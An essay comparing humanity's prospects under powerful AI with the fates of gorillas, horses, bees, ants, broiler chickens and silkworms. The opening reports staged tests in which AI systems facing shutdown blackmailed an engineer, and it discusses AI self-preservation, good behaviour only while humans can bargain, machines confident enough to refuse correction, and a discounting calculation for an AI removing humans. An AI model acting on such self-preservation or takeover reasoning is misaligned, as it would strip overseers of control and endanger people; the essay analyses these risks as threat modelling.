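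People can also design an AI system without choosing its aims. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) located the danger in objectives that people give a system but specify badly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he now argues that developers are training AI systems to imitate people, and that this will likely produce "imitation humans" with human objectives such as staying alive and gaining power. As evidence, he cites tests in which systems facing shutdown blackmailed the engineer responsible. The tests were staged, so they show that systems can behave this way, but not how often they would. Imitation might also help, because people write a great deal about protecting one another, and some write about protecting gorillas, so a system could learn those attitudes too. But developers would not have deliberately chosen either the protective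 attitudes or the drive for survival and power.

Unlike gorillas, humans can also bargain. They can make agreements, threaten to withhold electricity and offer an AI system things that it wants. This matters most while AI systems still need people, and Russell expects a capable system to take that into account. In the September interview with NDTV, he argued that AI systems have no incentive to cause a catastrophe from which governments could recover, because governments would then shut the industry down, so any catastrophe they planned would be irreversible. This assumes that the systems have long-term plans and care about their own survival. If they do, their good behaviour while people can still bargain is poor evidence of how they would behave later.

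### Intelligence, culture and time

People with modern brains lived in Africa for most of their history without threatening gorillas as a species, although the gorilla comparison attributes human dominance to intelligence. Bostrom's first chapter helps explain the delay. He says that relatively minor changes in the brain allowed humans to think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture over generations. Farming then supported denser populations, where more people had ideas and ideas spread more easily.

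He illustrates the acceleration with how long human productive capacity took to grow enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. A few hundred thousand years ago, this took about a million years. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Human brains changed far less over that period than knowledge, population and organisation. Intelligence made these developments possible, but humans also needed cooperation and a lot of time.

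A highly intelligent AI system might likewise lack factories, allies or experience of running things at first. But it need not accumulate knowledge as slowly as humans did, because developers train it on what people have already written. Russell expects every general-purpose AI system to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. If copies of such a system also cooperated well, they could start with many of the advantages that took humans thousands of years to develop. The role of culture therefore gives little reason to expect a long delay.

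### Why people protected gorillas, and how late

The protection of mountain gorillas is encouraging for two reasons. First, it needed only a small minority of people, many of them paid. If AI systems varied as much as people do, humans might similarly survive because a few systems valued them and could restrain the rest. Second, protecting the gorillas took a few hundred salaries and two small forests, which are a tiny part of what humans own.

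But the minority of people who protected the gorillas acted late, after the Virunga population had fallen to about 250, and similar concern has not prevented the collapse of the Grauer's gorilla population. The protectors also had the support of governments and laws. A few AI systems that cared about humans would need similar support, or enough power of their own, to protect them.

Protecting gorillas takes few resources because there are so few of them. Two forests are enough for a thousand gorillas, but eight billion people need farmland, fresh water and energy across much of the Earth. A caretaker willing to give up only a small share of its resources might keep a few thousand humans alive and consider the species saved.

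### Machines that defer to people

Russell's answer to the gorilla problem is to change what AI systems are designed to do. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He proposes instead building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. They would learn from what people say and do, and their uncertainty would give them a reason to accept correction.

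Russell describes this formally as an assistance game. In the simplest version, a human and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of human preferences and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Russell reports that a robot in this position never has an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

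For example, suppose a robot is considering an action that it estimates has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing the owner 10 points.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, and the owner stops it only when the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

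The robot does best by leaving the decision to the owner, because the owner has information that it lacks. It therefore does not need a separate rule telling it to obey.

This advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 2, no more than acting at once. In this example, the robot gains by deferring only if the owner is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A machine far more capable than people might become very confident about what they want, and would then have little reason to let them overrule it. This might do no harm if the machine was right, but if it was wrong, people would have lost their way of correcting it.

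Russell acknowledges that much remains unsolved. People often act against their own preferences, so a machine that watched someone lose at chess might conclude that the person wanted to lose. Preferences also differ between people and change over time, and a machine might learn to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. In an interview with the Estonian science site ERR Novaator (*TI pioneer*), Russell criticised current chatbots for telling users what they want to hear, and again recommended AI that is never fully certain of its objective.

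Russell concedes much of the objection about design. If people can build machines that defer to them, greater machine intelligence does not have to put humans in the position of gorillas. The gorilla problem is then a warning about one way of building AI, rather than a general law about what happens to less intelligent species. But he does not think being the designer is enough, because the standard model makes a loss of control "almost inevitable". Designing the machines helps only if developers adopt a different method and that method works.

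Even success would leave open whether people stay autonomous. Russell worries about enfeeblement, in which people grow weaker because machines run civilisation for them. Machines that understood human interests might require people to keep making an effort, but people might prefer to build machines that demanded less.

Every developer would also have to use the safer design. Russell compares the problem to malware, which governments have failed to stop, and fears that someone might deliberately deploy a system without the safeguards. In September 2026 he argued that slowing AI development was not enough. He wants governments to forbid developers from releasing an AI system until they have shown that it meets essential safety requirements, as governments already do with aircraft and medicines.

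## Horses and honeybees, kept because they were useful

Mountain gorillas owe much of their protection to people who think the species should exist. People have kept horses and honeybees for more practical reasons. Horses pulled ploughs and carriages, and honeybees still make honey and pollinate crops. The oldest version of the AI analogy relies on this kind of usefulness. It is partly reassuring because it suggests that machines would look after humans as long as humans were useful to them.

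### Butler's reassurance

Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while running a sheep farm in New Zealand. In June 1863 he published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius (reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). It argues that machines are developing far faster than animals or plants ever did, and that people are creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Butler predicts that humans will in time become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

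Butler then argues that this might be an improvement. People on the whole treat their domestic animals kindly, he says, and machines will treat people kindly because they will need people to feed and repair them and build new ones. To illustrate this need, he imagines that every animal in Britain except humans dies while the country is cut off from foreign trade. The loss of human life would be fearful, he says, and machines would be at least as badly off without people.

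But Butler writes that machines will depend on humans only until they can reproduce by themselves. He thinks this is very remote, though he notices that machines already help to make other machines and that people have every reason to encourage it. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and writes that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

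*Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that scholars disagree about whether Butler meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory. Butler also changed his mind about machines. In an 1865 article he called it a mistake to treat them as living things that might triumph over humanity, and described them instead as extra limbs that people add to their bodies. That description fits an umbrella or a railway better than it fits an AI system that could pursue a goal for days without anyone directing it.

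Butler repeats the reassuring passage almost word for word in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. Three chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded them. Its writer attributes the reassuring view to other people. He says many seem willing to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they expect to be better off as domestic animals than they are now. In this version the machines will rule with a rod of iron, but they still will not eat anyone. The writer thinks it shameful to accept the position of a well-kept animal, even if the optimists are right about how machines would treat people.

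The treatise also describes how people depend on machines. Steam power has let the population grow, so taking it away now would be like suddenly doubling the population with no extra food, rather than returning people to their earlier condition. People must therefore choose between much suffering now and gradual replacement later. Lo and Zhao have since modeled Butler's conjecture formally, but his premise that need leads to kindness can also be tested on the animal he chose.

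### What happened to horses

For a long time, new technology did not reduce the demand for horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, horses remained central to the English and later the American economy for 600 years before 1900, and people who predicted their decline were repeatedly wrong. Trains replaced stagecoaches, but passengers and freight still needed horses to reach the station. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

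Cars and tractors could do most of the work that earlier machines had left to horses. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, describes the effect of this change. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from its totals.

| Period | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 to 1940 | 26 to 14.5 | 3% |
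| 1940 to 1950 | 14.5 to 7.8 | 6% |
| 1950 to 1958 | 7.8 to 3.3 | 10% |

In 1940 there was one tractor for every four American farms, and by 1956 there was about one for each. Many farmers kept a horse or mule after it was no longer much use. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked these animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days in the year.

Europe's horse population has fallen by 90 per cent since 1890, compared with 40 per cent worldwide, according to Our World in Data figures that Charles Dillon cites in *On comparative advantage and AGI*. Britain had roughly 3 million horses around 1900 and has fewer than 1 million today.

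Much of the early decline required no killing. If a horse lives for 20 years on average, about 5 per cent of a stable population dies each year and births replace them. If farmers bred fewer than half as many foals, the population could therefore fall by 3 per cent a year. Reduced breeding alone could not produce a fall of 10 per cent a year unless the remaining animals were very old. Csorba's figures show that slaughter had become important by then. Between 1940 and 1958, federally inspected plants turned about 3.4 million horses and mules into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, while the number on farms fell by about 11 million. From 1948 onwards, the slaughter equalled about 40 per cent of the yearly fall.

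Exports mattered less in the United States than in Britain, where dealers shipped many worn-out working horses to slaughterhouses on the Continent. Allied armies bought around a million American horses and mules during the First World War, but that was before their numbers on farms began to fall.

Butler was right that people looked after horses while they needed them, at least well enough to keep them working and breeding. But that protection ended when the need did, and horse numbers collapsed without owners having to dislike the animals. The horses could not respond because, although the species can live without people, owners decided which working horses would breed.

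### What the remaining horses are for

The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* estimates that the United States had 6.65 million horses in 2023. This is about twice the figure for the late 1950s, but the two are hard to compare because the earlier government count included only animals on farms. Few of today's horses do the work that their ancestors did. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) estimates that Maryland households own about 93,000 horses, of which 46 per cent are for recreation, 25 per cent for racing and 15 per cent for competitions. Only 3 per cent are traditional working horses, although this figure excludes horses owned by Amish families.

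So a species can lose its main use and survive because its caretaker finds another. But the new use did not save the same kinds of animals. Registrations of thoroughbred foals rose from about 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 in the late 1980s, while the numbers of mules and donkeys collapsed. If AI systems stopped needing human labour but enjoyed human art or conversation, they might likewise keep the people who could provide these and have no reason to keep anyone else.

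Leisure has also been a less secure basis for keeping horses than work was in the nineteenth century, because people can give up an animal they keep for pleasure when money is short. Eleven American breed registries together recorded about 277,000 foals in 2001 and 105,000 in 2019, a decline that the Foundation links to the recession of the late 2000s. Registrations had risen to 124,000 by 2022. American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released* reports that the total number of horses fell from 7.2 million in 2017 to 6.6 million in 2023.

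### Leontief's comparison

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses in a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering, reproduced by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). He argued that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced muscles but needed minds to guide them, so demand for workers and their wages rose for two centuries. In his view, computers also replace mental work, so the role of humans as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish", as the role of horses had when tractors arrived.

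Leontief doubted economists' common reply that workers who lose one job can find another. He thought this was no more certain than the claim that horses would find a new economic use after losing their place in transport and farming. Lower wages would not save the workers for long either. Farmers could have delayed buying tractors by feeding their horses fewer oats, but tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food. Leontief believed machines could not replace creative imagination, but he thought only a few outstanding people could make a living from it.

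Leontief argued that markets alone would treat redundant workers as they had treated redundant horses, but that governments could prevent this. If horses had been able to vote, he joked, Congress might have put all 20 million of them out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. For workers, he recommended shorter hours and payments to supplement wages. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) reported that most economists still rejected the comparison, although that consensus was starting to weaken.

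### What people have that horses lacked

Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that human labour might one day lose most of its value, but say Leontief missed several differences between people and horses.

They think the difference that will matter most in the near term is that people want other people's company. Customers return to a bar partly for the welcome, and students work harder for a good teacher. Humans can also own capital, so they can live on profits if they cannot live on wages. They can vote for policies that share those profits, as Alaskans did when they created a fund that pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend from oil revenue, which was $1,884 in 2014. People can also revolt if everything else fails.

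Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge a weakness in relying on ownership. They cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population in every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of total wealth. For most people, then, living on capital would require redistribution, which takes votes or the threat of unrest.

These protections differ in how well they would survive powerful AI. Ownership depends entirely on institutions. A person owns shares because a register lists them and courts and police will enforce the entry. If AI systems ran the companies, advised the courts and drafted the laws, they could leave people's shares in place but reduce what those shares entitle them to. Elections also depend on institutions, since a vote counts only if officials carry out the result. Governments have had practical reasons to respect voters,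 including their need for taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers, and AI could weaken all of these reasons.

Revolt depends less on law. A strike hurts employers who need the workers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. But a strike would achieve little in an automated factory, and automated security forces might not refuse. The wish for human company depends least on institutions, because it comes from what people enjoy. But it provides an income only if those with money spend it on human company, and an AI system that owned most of the wealth might not.

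Humans still have all of these protections, which horses never had, and this is a good reason to doubt that human workers will simply repeat the history of horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect votes and revolts to matter even more once most people's income from labour declines. But governments may need voters less by then than they do today, so the safest time to secure a share of the capital is before labour loses its value.

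### Where the saved money goes

The newest reply to Leontief, *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026), gives more weight to human company. The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI already speeds up many tasks. He argues that when AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, and the effect on workers depends on how much human labour goes into what customers buy next. Horses had no second market for their labour, but as factories made goods cheaper during the twentieth century, Americans moved their spending towards services such as health care and restaurants, where a larger share of the price goes to workers.

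Albrecht says that demand for human labour would vanish only if no dollar that anyone spends went to human workers at any stage of production. In his deliberately pessimistic calculation, AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and human labour makes up at least 30 per cent of the value of the rest. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of all spending.

This sets the standard for a "horse outcome" too high, because horses did not disappear either. Their number in the United States fell by nearly 90 per cent, and some still had work. If workers now receive about 60 per cent of income and their share fell to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep their total pay unchanged. Albrecht is right that labour's share can shrink while total demand for labour rises, but his minimum does not show that demand would rise.

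He also presents an opposing case by Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services. Original Coca-Cola's share of the American soft drink market fell from half to less than a fifth because companies kept adding alternatives, although many people still like it. Albrecht replies with experiments in which exclusive access raised the value people placed on human-made art by 44 per cent and on AI-made art by 21 per cent. These results support the view that human buyers will keep paying for human work, but they don't show how much wealth those buyers will have.

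### Keeping humans as people keep bees

Honeybees offer a more hopeful comparison than horses, because no machine has replaced them. Bees sting, and people could probably eradicate them from most places, but crops need pollination and nobody has a cheap substitute for insects, so people who learned how pollination works had a reason to protect bees. The hopeful argument is that a highly capable AI system might similarly discover that humans provide something it could not easily replace. It might even keep humans in case they became useful later, although a small population would be enough for that.

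A caretaker that needs a species has reason to keep it productive, which may or may not be good for the individual animals. Beekeepers breed honeybee queens, sometimes by artificial insemination, and kill those that perform badly. They calm the bees with smoke, truck the hives from orchard to orchard, and replace the honey they take with sugar syrup.

The number of managed hives worldwide has roughly doubled since the early 1960s, to about 100 million. It has changed with the demand for honey and pollination and with the cost of keeping bees. In the United States, however, the number of managed colonies fell from about 6 million in 1947 to about 2.5 million by the late 2010s.

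Many wild pollinators have declined during the same period. Half of the bumblebee species that lived in Oklahoma in 1949 were gone by 2013. A few have done well, such as the common eastern bumblebee, which tolerates pesticides. Records for most wild insects are too poor to give a reliable global figure, but habitat loss and pesticides have clearly harmed many species.

Wild bees pollinate crops too, so usefulness alone did not protect them. A beekeeper owns honeybee hives and earns money from them, while a farmer who preserves a meadow for wild bees pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the neighbours. The same could happen to humans if there were many competing AI systems. Each might benefit a little from a healthy human population but leave it to the others to support it.

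### Ants and trade

People who doubt that AI would have any use for humans often say that humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) points out that ants could provide useful services that no one can take by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack in a wall. She therefore thinks that people misidentify the obstacle to trade when they say that ants have nothing people want, or nothing that people could not simply take.

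She estimates that employing a colony of a million ants might cost $5 a day. Each ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so the colony needs 2 kilograms of food, which costs about $3 as sugar, and the other $2 is extra pay. A colony of meat ants can strip perhaps 70 grams a day from a carcass, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could then clean that floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

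Grace argues that people do not trade with ants because they cannot tell the ants what they want or promise them anything in return. Even a simple agreement, in which the ants left a house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. This obstacle would not arise with AI systems, because they can talk to people. They would not need to explain their most advanced ideas, since much useful trade requires only simple instructions.

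Grace also concedes that ants can do things people cannot, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything humans do. Her argument gives a reason to think that humans would not become useless as soon as AI became powerful, but it does not establish how long they would remain useful. A commenter on Simon Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI* adds that people cannot build a robot as small and reliable as an ant, while a superintelligent system could probably build a better worker than a human.

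Honeybees also show that an animal can be useful without being able to trade. Beekeepers arrange the bees' surroundings so that what the bees do anyway produces honey and pollination. Unlike bees, humans could ask an AI for better terms, but whether they got them would depend on what they could refuse to provide.

### A wage too low to live on

The principle of comparative advantage is a reason to expect trade even when one party is better at everything. Both parties gain if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least. For example, if an AI system and a human can each spend an hour either writing analyses or making repairs, both can gain when each concentrates on the task that requires giving up less of the other task than it would for their partner.

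| | Analyses per hour | Repairs per hour | Analyses given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI system is a hundred times better than the human at repairs and a thousand times better at analyses. It still gains if it trades fewer than 10 analyses for each repair, and the human gains if he or she receives more than 1. At 5 analyses per repair, a human who works ten hours a day gets 50 analyses instead of the 10 he or she could have written alone.

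Now suppose that the land and energy needed to keep a person alive for a day could instead run the AI system for an hour. The system would produce 1,000 analyses in that hour, so nobody will sell the land and energy for less than that. A person can do at most 10 repairs a day and sell each for just under 10 analyses, earning slightly less than 100. Trade still benefits both sides, but the person's wage covers less than a tenth of the cost of living.

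This happened to horses. In Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong writes that after the peak in horse numbers, an additional horse was not worth its feed and care, although horses were as strong and capable as ever. He asks what would happen to people without property if the same became true of them. Dillon likewise says that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, not what anyone gets paid. Wages can already be too low; he notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet.

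The example depends on people and AI systems competing for the same resources. If AI systems could not use farmland, or ran on energy that people had no other use for, food might stay cheap and a wage of 100 analyses might buy plenty. According to the discussion under Lermen's post, the economist Noah Smith, who believes comparative advantage could preserve human jobs, makes an exception for this kind of competition. Ownership would also change the result, because a person who owned the land could live on it, or rent it to the AI system for 1,000 analyses a day, and never need a job. Humans, unlike horses, could also go on trading with one another, provided they kept enough land and energy to live on.

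That protection assumes that the stronger party respects property. Lermen objects that the argument from comparative advantage covers only trading and being left alone, while a much stronger party can also take what it wants. He gives the treatment of Native Americans as an example. A commenter answers that European colonists traded with them extensively, for furs, deerskins and other goods, and Lermen replies that the colonists took far more than they bought. Both can be right, since Native Americans were useful trading partners and still lost most of their land.

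Another commenter argues that being more powerful does not by itself make taking better than trading, and that the stronger party should choose whichever uses fewer resources. People would gladly give mosquitoes cattle blood if the mosquitoes stopped biting in return, the commenter says, because this would be cheaper than eradicating them. Lermen's side replies that removing humans would require resources only once, while letting them keep the land and energy they use would tie up those resources permanently.

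Suppose that sharing the Earth with humans reduces an AI system's output by 1 unit a year, after counting everything humans do for it, and that the system discounts future output by 5 per cent a year. The permanent loss is then worth 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 units, today. If the system had no other reason to spare humans, it would gain by removing them if it could do so for less than 20 units. A system that discounted the future less would be willing to give up more. If humans added more output than they took away, the system would lose by removing them, but that protection could end, as it did for horses when tractors replaced them.

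## Broiler chickens and silkworms, bred until they cannot live alone

Broiler chickens and domestic silkworms can no longer live without people. Horses still can, although their numbers collapsed when people stopped needing them for work. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018) conclude in *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* that broilers cannot live without intensive human intervention. *KAIKObase*, a paper about a silkworm genome database, describes the domestic silkworm as "completely dependent on humans for survival and reproduction".

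A population can come to need a caretaker in at least five ways. Breeders may select for a product even when this harms the animals' health, unused abilities may decay, and harmful mutations may build up in a small breeding population. The population may grow far larger than the land could feed unaided, or become so uniform that one disease can infect all of it. The last two matter most for the comparison with AI because they can develop without anyone controlling reproduction.

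### Growth at the cost of health

For most of their history with people, chickens changed little in size. Bennett and colleagues compared 486 leg bones from 74 archaeological sites in London with those of modern birds. Until about 1340, London's chickens were roughly as large as red junglefowl. They became larger over the next three centuries, then stayed about the same size until 1900. Siegel (2023) notes in *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* that chicken meat was only a by-product of egg farming until about a century ago. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, the modern industry began with a "Chicken of Tomorrow" competition in 1945, after which breeders crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial broilers.

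Better feed and housing could explain some of the growth since then. Researchers at the University of Alberta separated their effect from that of breeding by raising three strains on the same modern feed. Two strains had not been selectively bred since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. After 56 days, the birds weighed an average of 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams, respectively. The feed suited the 2005 strain best, which may have exaggerated the gap, but a more than fourfold difference under the same conditions must be mostly genetic.

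The new birds also needed less feed to gain weight. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that they needed 1.9 grams of feed for each gram they gained, compared with 2.9 grams for the 1957 strain. Their breast muscle grew the most. At five weeks it makes up nearly 18 per cent of a modern broiler's body, twice the share in a line that breeders have left alone since the 1950s.

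Broilers' hearts and lungs have not grown in proportion to the muscle they must supply with oxygen. A shortage of oxygen can lead to ascites, in which the heart struggles and fluid collects in the belly. In one comparison of two strains, more birds died of ascites in the strain that gained more weight. The heavy breast also shifts a bird's centre of gravity, and many broilers go lame. These problems are common but not universal, and *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably causes the circulation to fail.

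Bennett and colleagues argue that broilers would not survive to maturity. They cite an experiment in which mortality rose sevenfold when farmers delayed slaughter from five weeks to nine, but they don't give the starting rate. If 1 per cent of the birds had died by five weeks, a sevenfold increase would still leave 93 per cent alive at nine.

The parents of broilers are better evidence of dependence, because they have to live long enough to breed. Genes that speed up growth tend to reduce egg-laying, so companies keep separate male lines, bred mainly for growth, and female lines, bred for both growth and eggs. Farmers must also ration the parents' food, or the birds grow too heavy to breed well. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes this rationing as increasingly strict. Broiler chicks hatch in incubators and spend their first week at 32 to 35°C,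 which replaces the warmth of a junglefowl hen.

Breeders could have chosen healthier birds that grow more slowly. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that such a bird, taking 56 days instead of about 34 to reach slaughter weight, would need 27 per cent more feed energy. According to *Effects of Different Rearing Systems (Cage vs. Free-Range) on Growth Performance*, consumers in China prefer slow-growing yellow-feathered birds for their flavour, and these birds made up 22 per cent of the 14.8 billion broilers produced there in 2024.

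Only these specialised strains of chicken have become dependent on humans. Siegel notes that junglefowl can still interbreed fully with domestic chickens, and feral chickens live without human care in several parts of the world.

### What silkworms can no longer do

In the wild, a mutation that stops a moth from flying usually disappears because moths that carry it leave few offspring. If people bring food, keep predators away and put males and females together, the same mutation does little harm and can spread. Biologists call this relaxed selection.

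Relaxed selection damages complicated abilities first. Suppose each gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance per generation of acquiring a mutation that breaks it, and silkworms have bred once a year for 5,000 years. If broken copies did no harm, about 5 per cent of the copies of any one gene would be broken by now. An ability that needed only that gene would survive in most animals. If an ability needed 100 genes, the chance of inheriting a working copy of every one would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. (This ignores the second copy that each animal carries, which would slow the loss.)

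Domestic silkmoths have wings but cannot fly. *Flight Muscle and Wing Mechanical Properties are Involved in Flightlessness* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared three domestic strains with a wild population. The domestic moths had heavier bodies for the size of their wings, more flexible wings and a smaller share of flight muscle. The extra weight may be a side effect of breeding for larger cocoons, so this breeding probably contributed to the loss of flight.

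In *A muscle-centered hierarchical breakdown underlies flight loss during silkworm domestication*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced flight loss to the caterpillar tissue that later forms the wings. Muscle cells are the most common type in this tissue in wild silkworms and mature in a regular sequence, but in domestic silkworms they are scarcer and stop developing partway. When the team reduced the activity of any one of four genes in wild silkworms, the adults had deformed wings and disorganised flight muscles. Increasing the activity of one of those genes in domestic silkworms did not restore flight and made their wings worse. Damaging a complicated ability may therefore be much easier than repairing it. The experiments do not show which fault came first during domestication.

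Domestic silkworms have also lost two behaviours that wild caterpillars need. A wild caterpillar climbs mulberry branches to find leaves, and when disturbed it grips the branch and stretches out stiffly like a twig. A domestic one waits for people to bring leaves and keeps eating when touched. In *Genetic Mapping of Climbing and Mimicry*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) crossed a wild female with a domestic male, and all the offspring showed both behaviours. They then mated these hybrids with domestic silkworms and put about 200 of the offspring in boxes with too few leaves, under mulberry seedlings. Some climbed about 50 centimetres to the fresh leaves, while others stayed in the boxes.

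The team compared the DNA of climbers and non-climbers and narrowed the search to part of one chromosome. Nearly all domestic silkworms carry the same gene variants there, which suggests that selection favoured those variants and that the ability to climb did not simply decay. Caterpillars that stay on their trays are easier to farm, so people may have bred from those. The team identified likely genes but did not prove that these genes cause the loss of climbing.

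Silkworms became dependent on humans without changes throughout their genome. *Transcriptome Sequencing and Positive Selected Genes Analysis of Bombyx mandarina* cites a comparison of wild and domestic silkworms that found signs of selection in 2.9 per cent of the genome, including 354 protein-coding genes. Some of that selection was for silk. According to *Single-Cell Deconvolution Reveals Phenotype-Associated Cellular States in the Silk Glands*, domestication favoured certain versions of the genes for silk proteins and of the genes that help supply their raw materials.

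### Harmful mutations in small populations

Natural selection works poorly in small populations because luck has a larger effect on which animals leave offspring. As a rule of thumb, selection cannot reliably remove a mutation if the harm it does is smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the effective number of breeding animals. This threshold is 1 per cent when N is 50 and 0.01 per cent when N is 5,000. A mutation that reduced survival by half a per cent could become common by chance in the smaller population, but would probably disappear from the larger one.

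Breeding heavily from a few parents can have a similar effect even in a large herd. For example, several prominent Holstein bulls carried a mutation that causes an inherited immune disorder, and farmers spread the mutation widely through artificial insemination (Muir, Wong and colleagues, 2008, *Genome-wide assessment of worldwide chicken SNP genetic diversity*).

The evidence that this has happened to commercial chickens is weaker. *Genetics of adaptation in modern chicken* reports that they have lost many rare gene variants because breeders use so few parents. But many rare variants are harmful, and *Artificial selection footprints in indigenous and commercial chicken genomes* found more rare variants in traditional local chickens than in commercial ones. Narrow breeding may therefore have removed some harmful mutations along with useful ones. Small traditional breeds can also be more inbred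 than industrial ones. *Genome-Wide SNP Analysis Reveals the Population Structure and the Conservation Status* compared 23 local Italian breeds with four commercial stocks and found the local breeds generally less diverse. One local breed, the Siciliana, scored 0.607 on a scale where 1 means complete inbreeding. Harmful mutations are a danger in small populations, but they are probably not the main reason that broilers need people.

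### More chickens than the land would feed

Even healthy chickens would be in trouble if there were billions too many of them. Bennett and colleagues estimate that 22.7 billion chickens were alive at any one time in 2016. The most abundant wild bird, the red-billed quelea, numbers about 1.5 billion. *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens* gives a newer figure of 27 billion for all poultry and a projection of 31 billion by 2031.

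The 2016 figure includes laying hens and backyard birds as well as broilers. People ate about 66 billion meat chickens that year. If each had lived for six weeks, about 7.6 billion would have been alive at any time, or a third of the total. Bennett and colleagues suspect that the consumption figure is too low, which would make the broilers' share larger.

These birds eat feed that is grown elsewhere and trucked to sheds holding up to 50,000 of them. In the United States, broilers and laying hens eat 58 million tonnes of grain and other concentrated feed a year, or about 160,000 tonnes a day. If the deliveries stopped and farmers let the birds out, the surrounding land could feed only a small fraction of them, and most would starve even if they were as fit as junglefowl.

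A flock too large to find enough food for itself therefore depends on people in a different way from silkworms. If hardy chickens lost their feed supply, most would die, but some might survive and breed. Silkworms could not survive without human care, even in small numbers.

### One disease in every shed

Three companies supply 90 per cent of the world's broiler chicks. They breed intensively from a small number of birds and multiply their offspring over three or four generations, so a single bird can have more than a million descendants. If those descendants share a weakness, a disease that exploits it could spread through farms on several continents.

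Muir and colleagues examined 2,551 places in the genome where chickens' DNA can differ by one letter to find out how much genetic variety remains. They tested 2,580 birds, including 1,440 from companies that together supplied about 90 per cent of meat chickens and 40 per cent of egg-layers. Nobody has DNA from the original domestic population, so the team estimated its variety by averaging across groups of related breeds. They counted the variants missing from each commercial line.

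On average, the lines were missing about 60 per cent of the genetic variants. For most lines, the missing share was close to 0.51 + 0.5F, where F measures inbreeding from 0 to 1. Even a little inbreeding removes many variants, because most are rare and the rare ones disappear first. Crossing every commercial line from every company would reduce inbreeding to about 10 per cent, but roughly half of the variants would still be missing. The industry lost most of these variants when it built its lines from a few breeds, and later breeding added less than 5 percentage points of inbreeding.

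Muir and colleagues worry that the missing variants include some that protect against disease, but they did not show that commercial birds are less resistant. Muir said in Mongabay's *Rise of industrial chicken farming imperils genetic stock of the industry* (2008), "Just what is missing is hard to determine". American maize is a clearer example of the danger. By 1970, most of the crop carried the same inherited trait, which seed companies used because it saved them from removing the male flowers by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to one strain of leaf blight, which destroyed about 15 per cent of the harvest.

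Deaths from avian influenza are less clearly a result of breeding. South Korea culled 10 million poultry in 2008, and farmers in the United States have lost more than 160 million birds to outbreaks since early 2022, most of them egg-laying hens. But the virus kills nearly all the chickens it infects, whatever their breed, and many of the birds died because authorities cull whole flocks to contain it. The losses are therefore better evidence of the danger of crowding than of the danger of missing genes. Broilers have suffered less than laying hens, partly because a flock that lives for only a few weeks has less time to catch the virus.

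### Hinton's chicken

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In an interview reported in RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025), he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the top intelligence should "ask a chicken". He often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, but in another interview, transcribed in The Singju Post (2025), he said this was a gut feeling.

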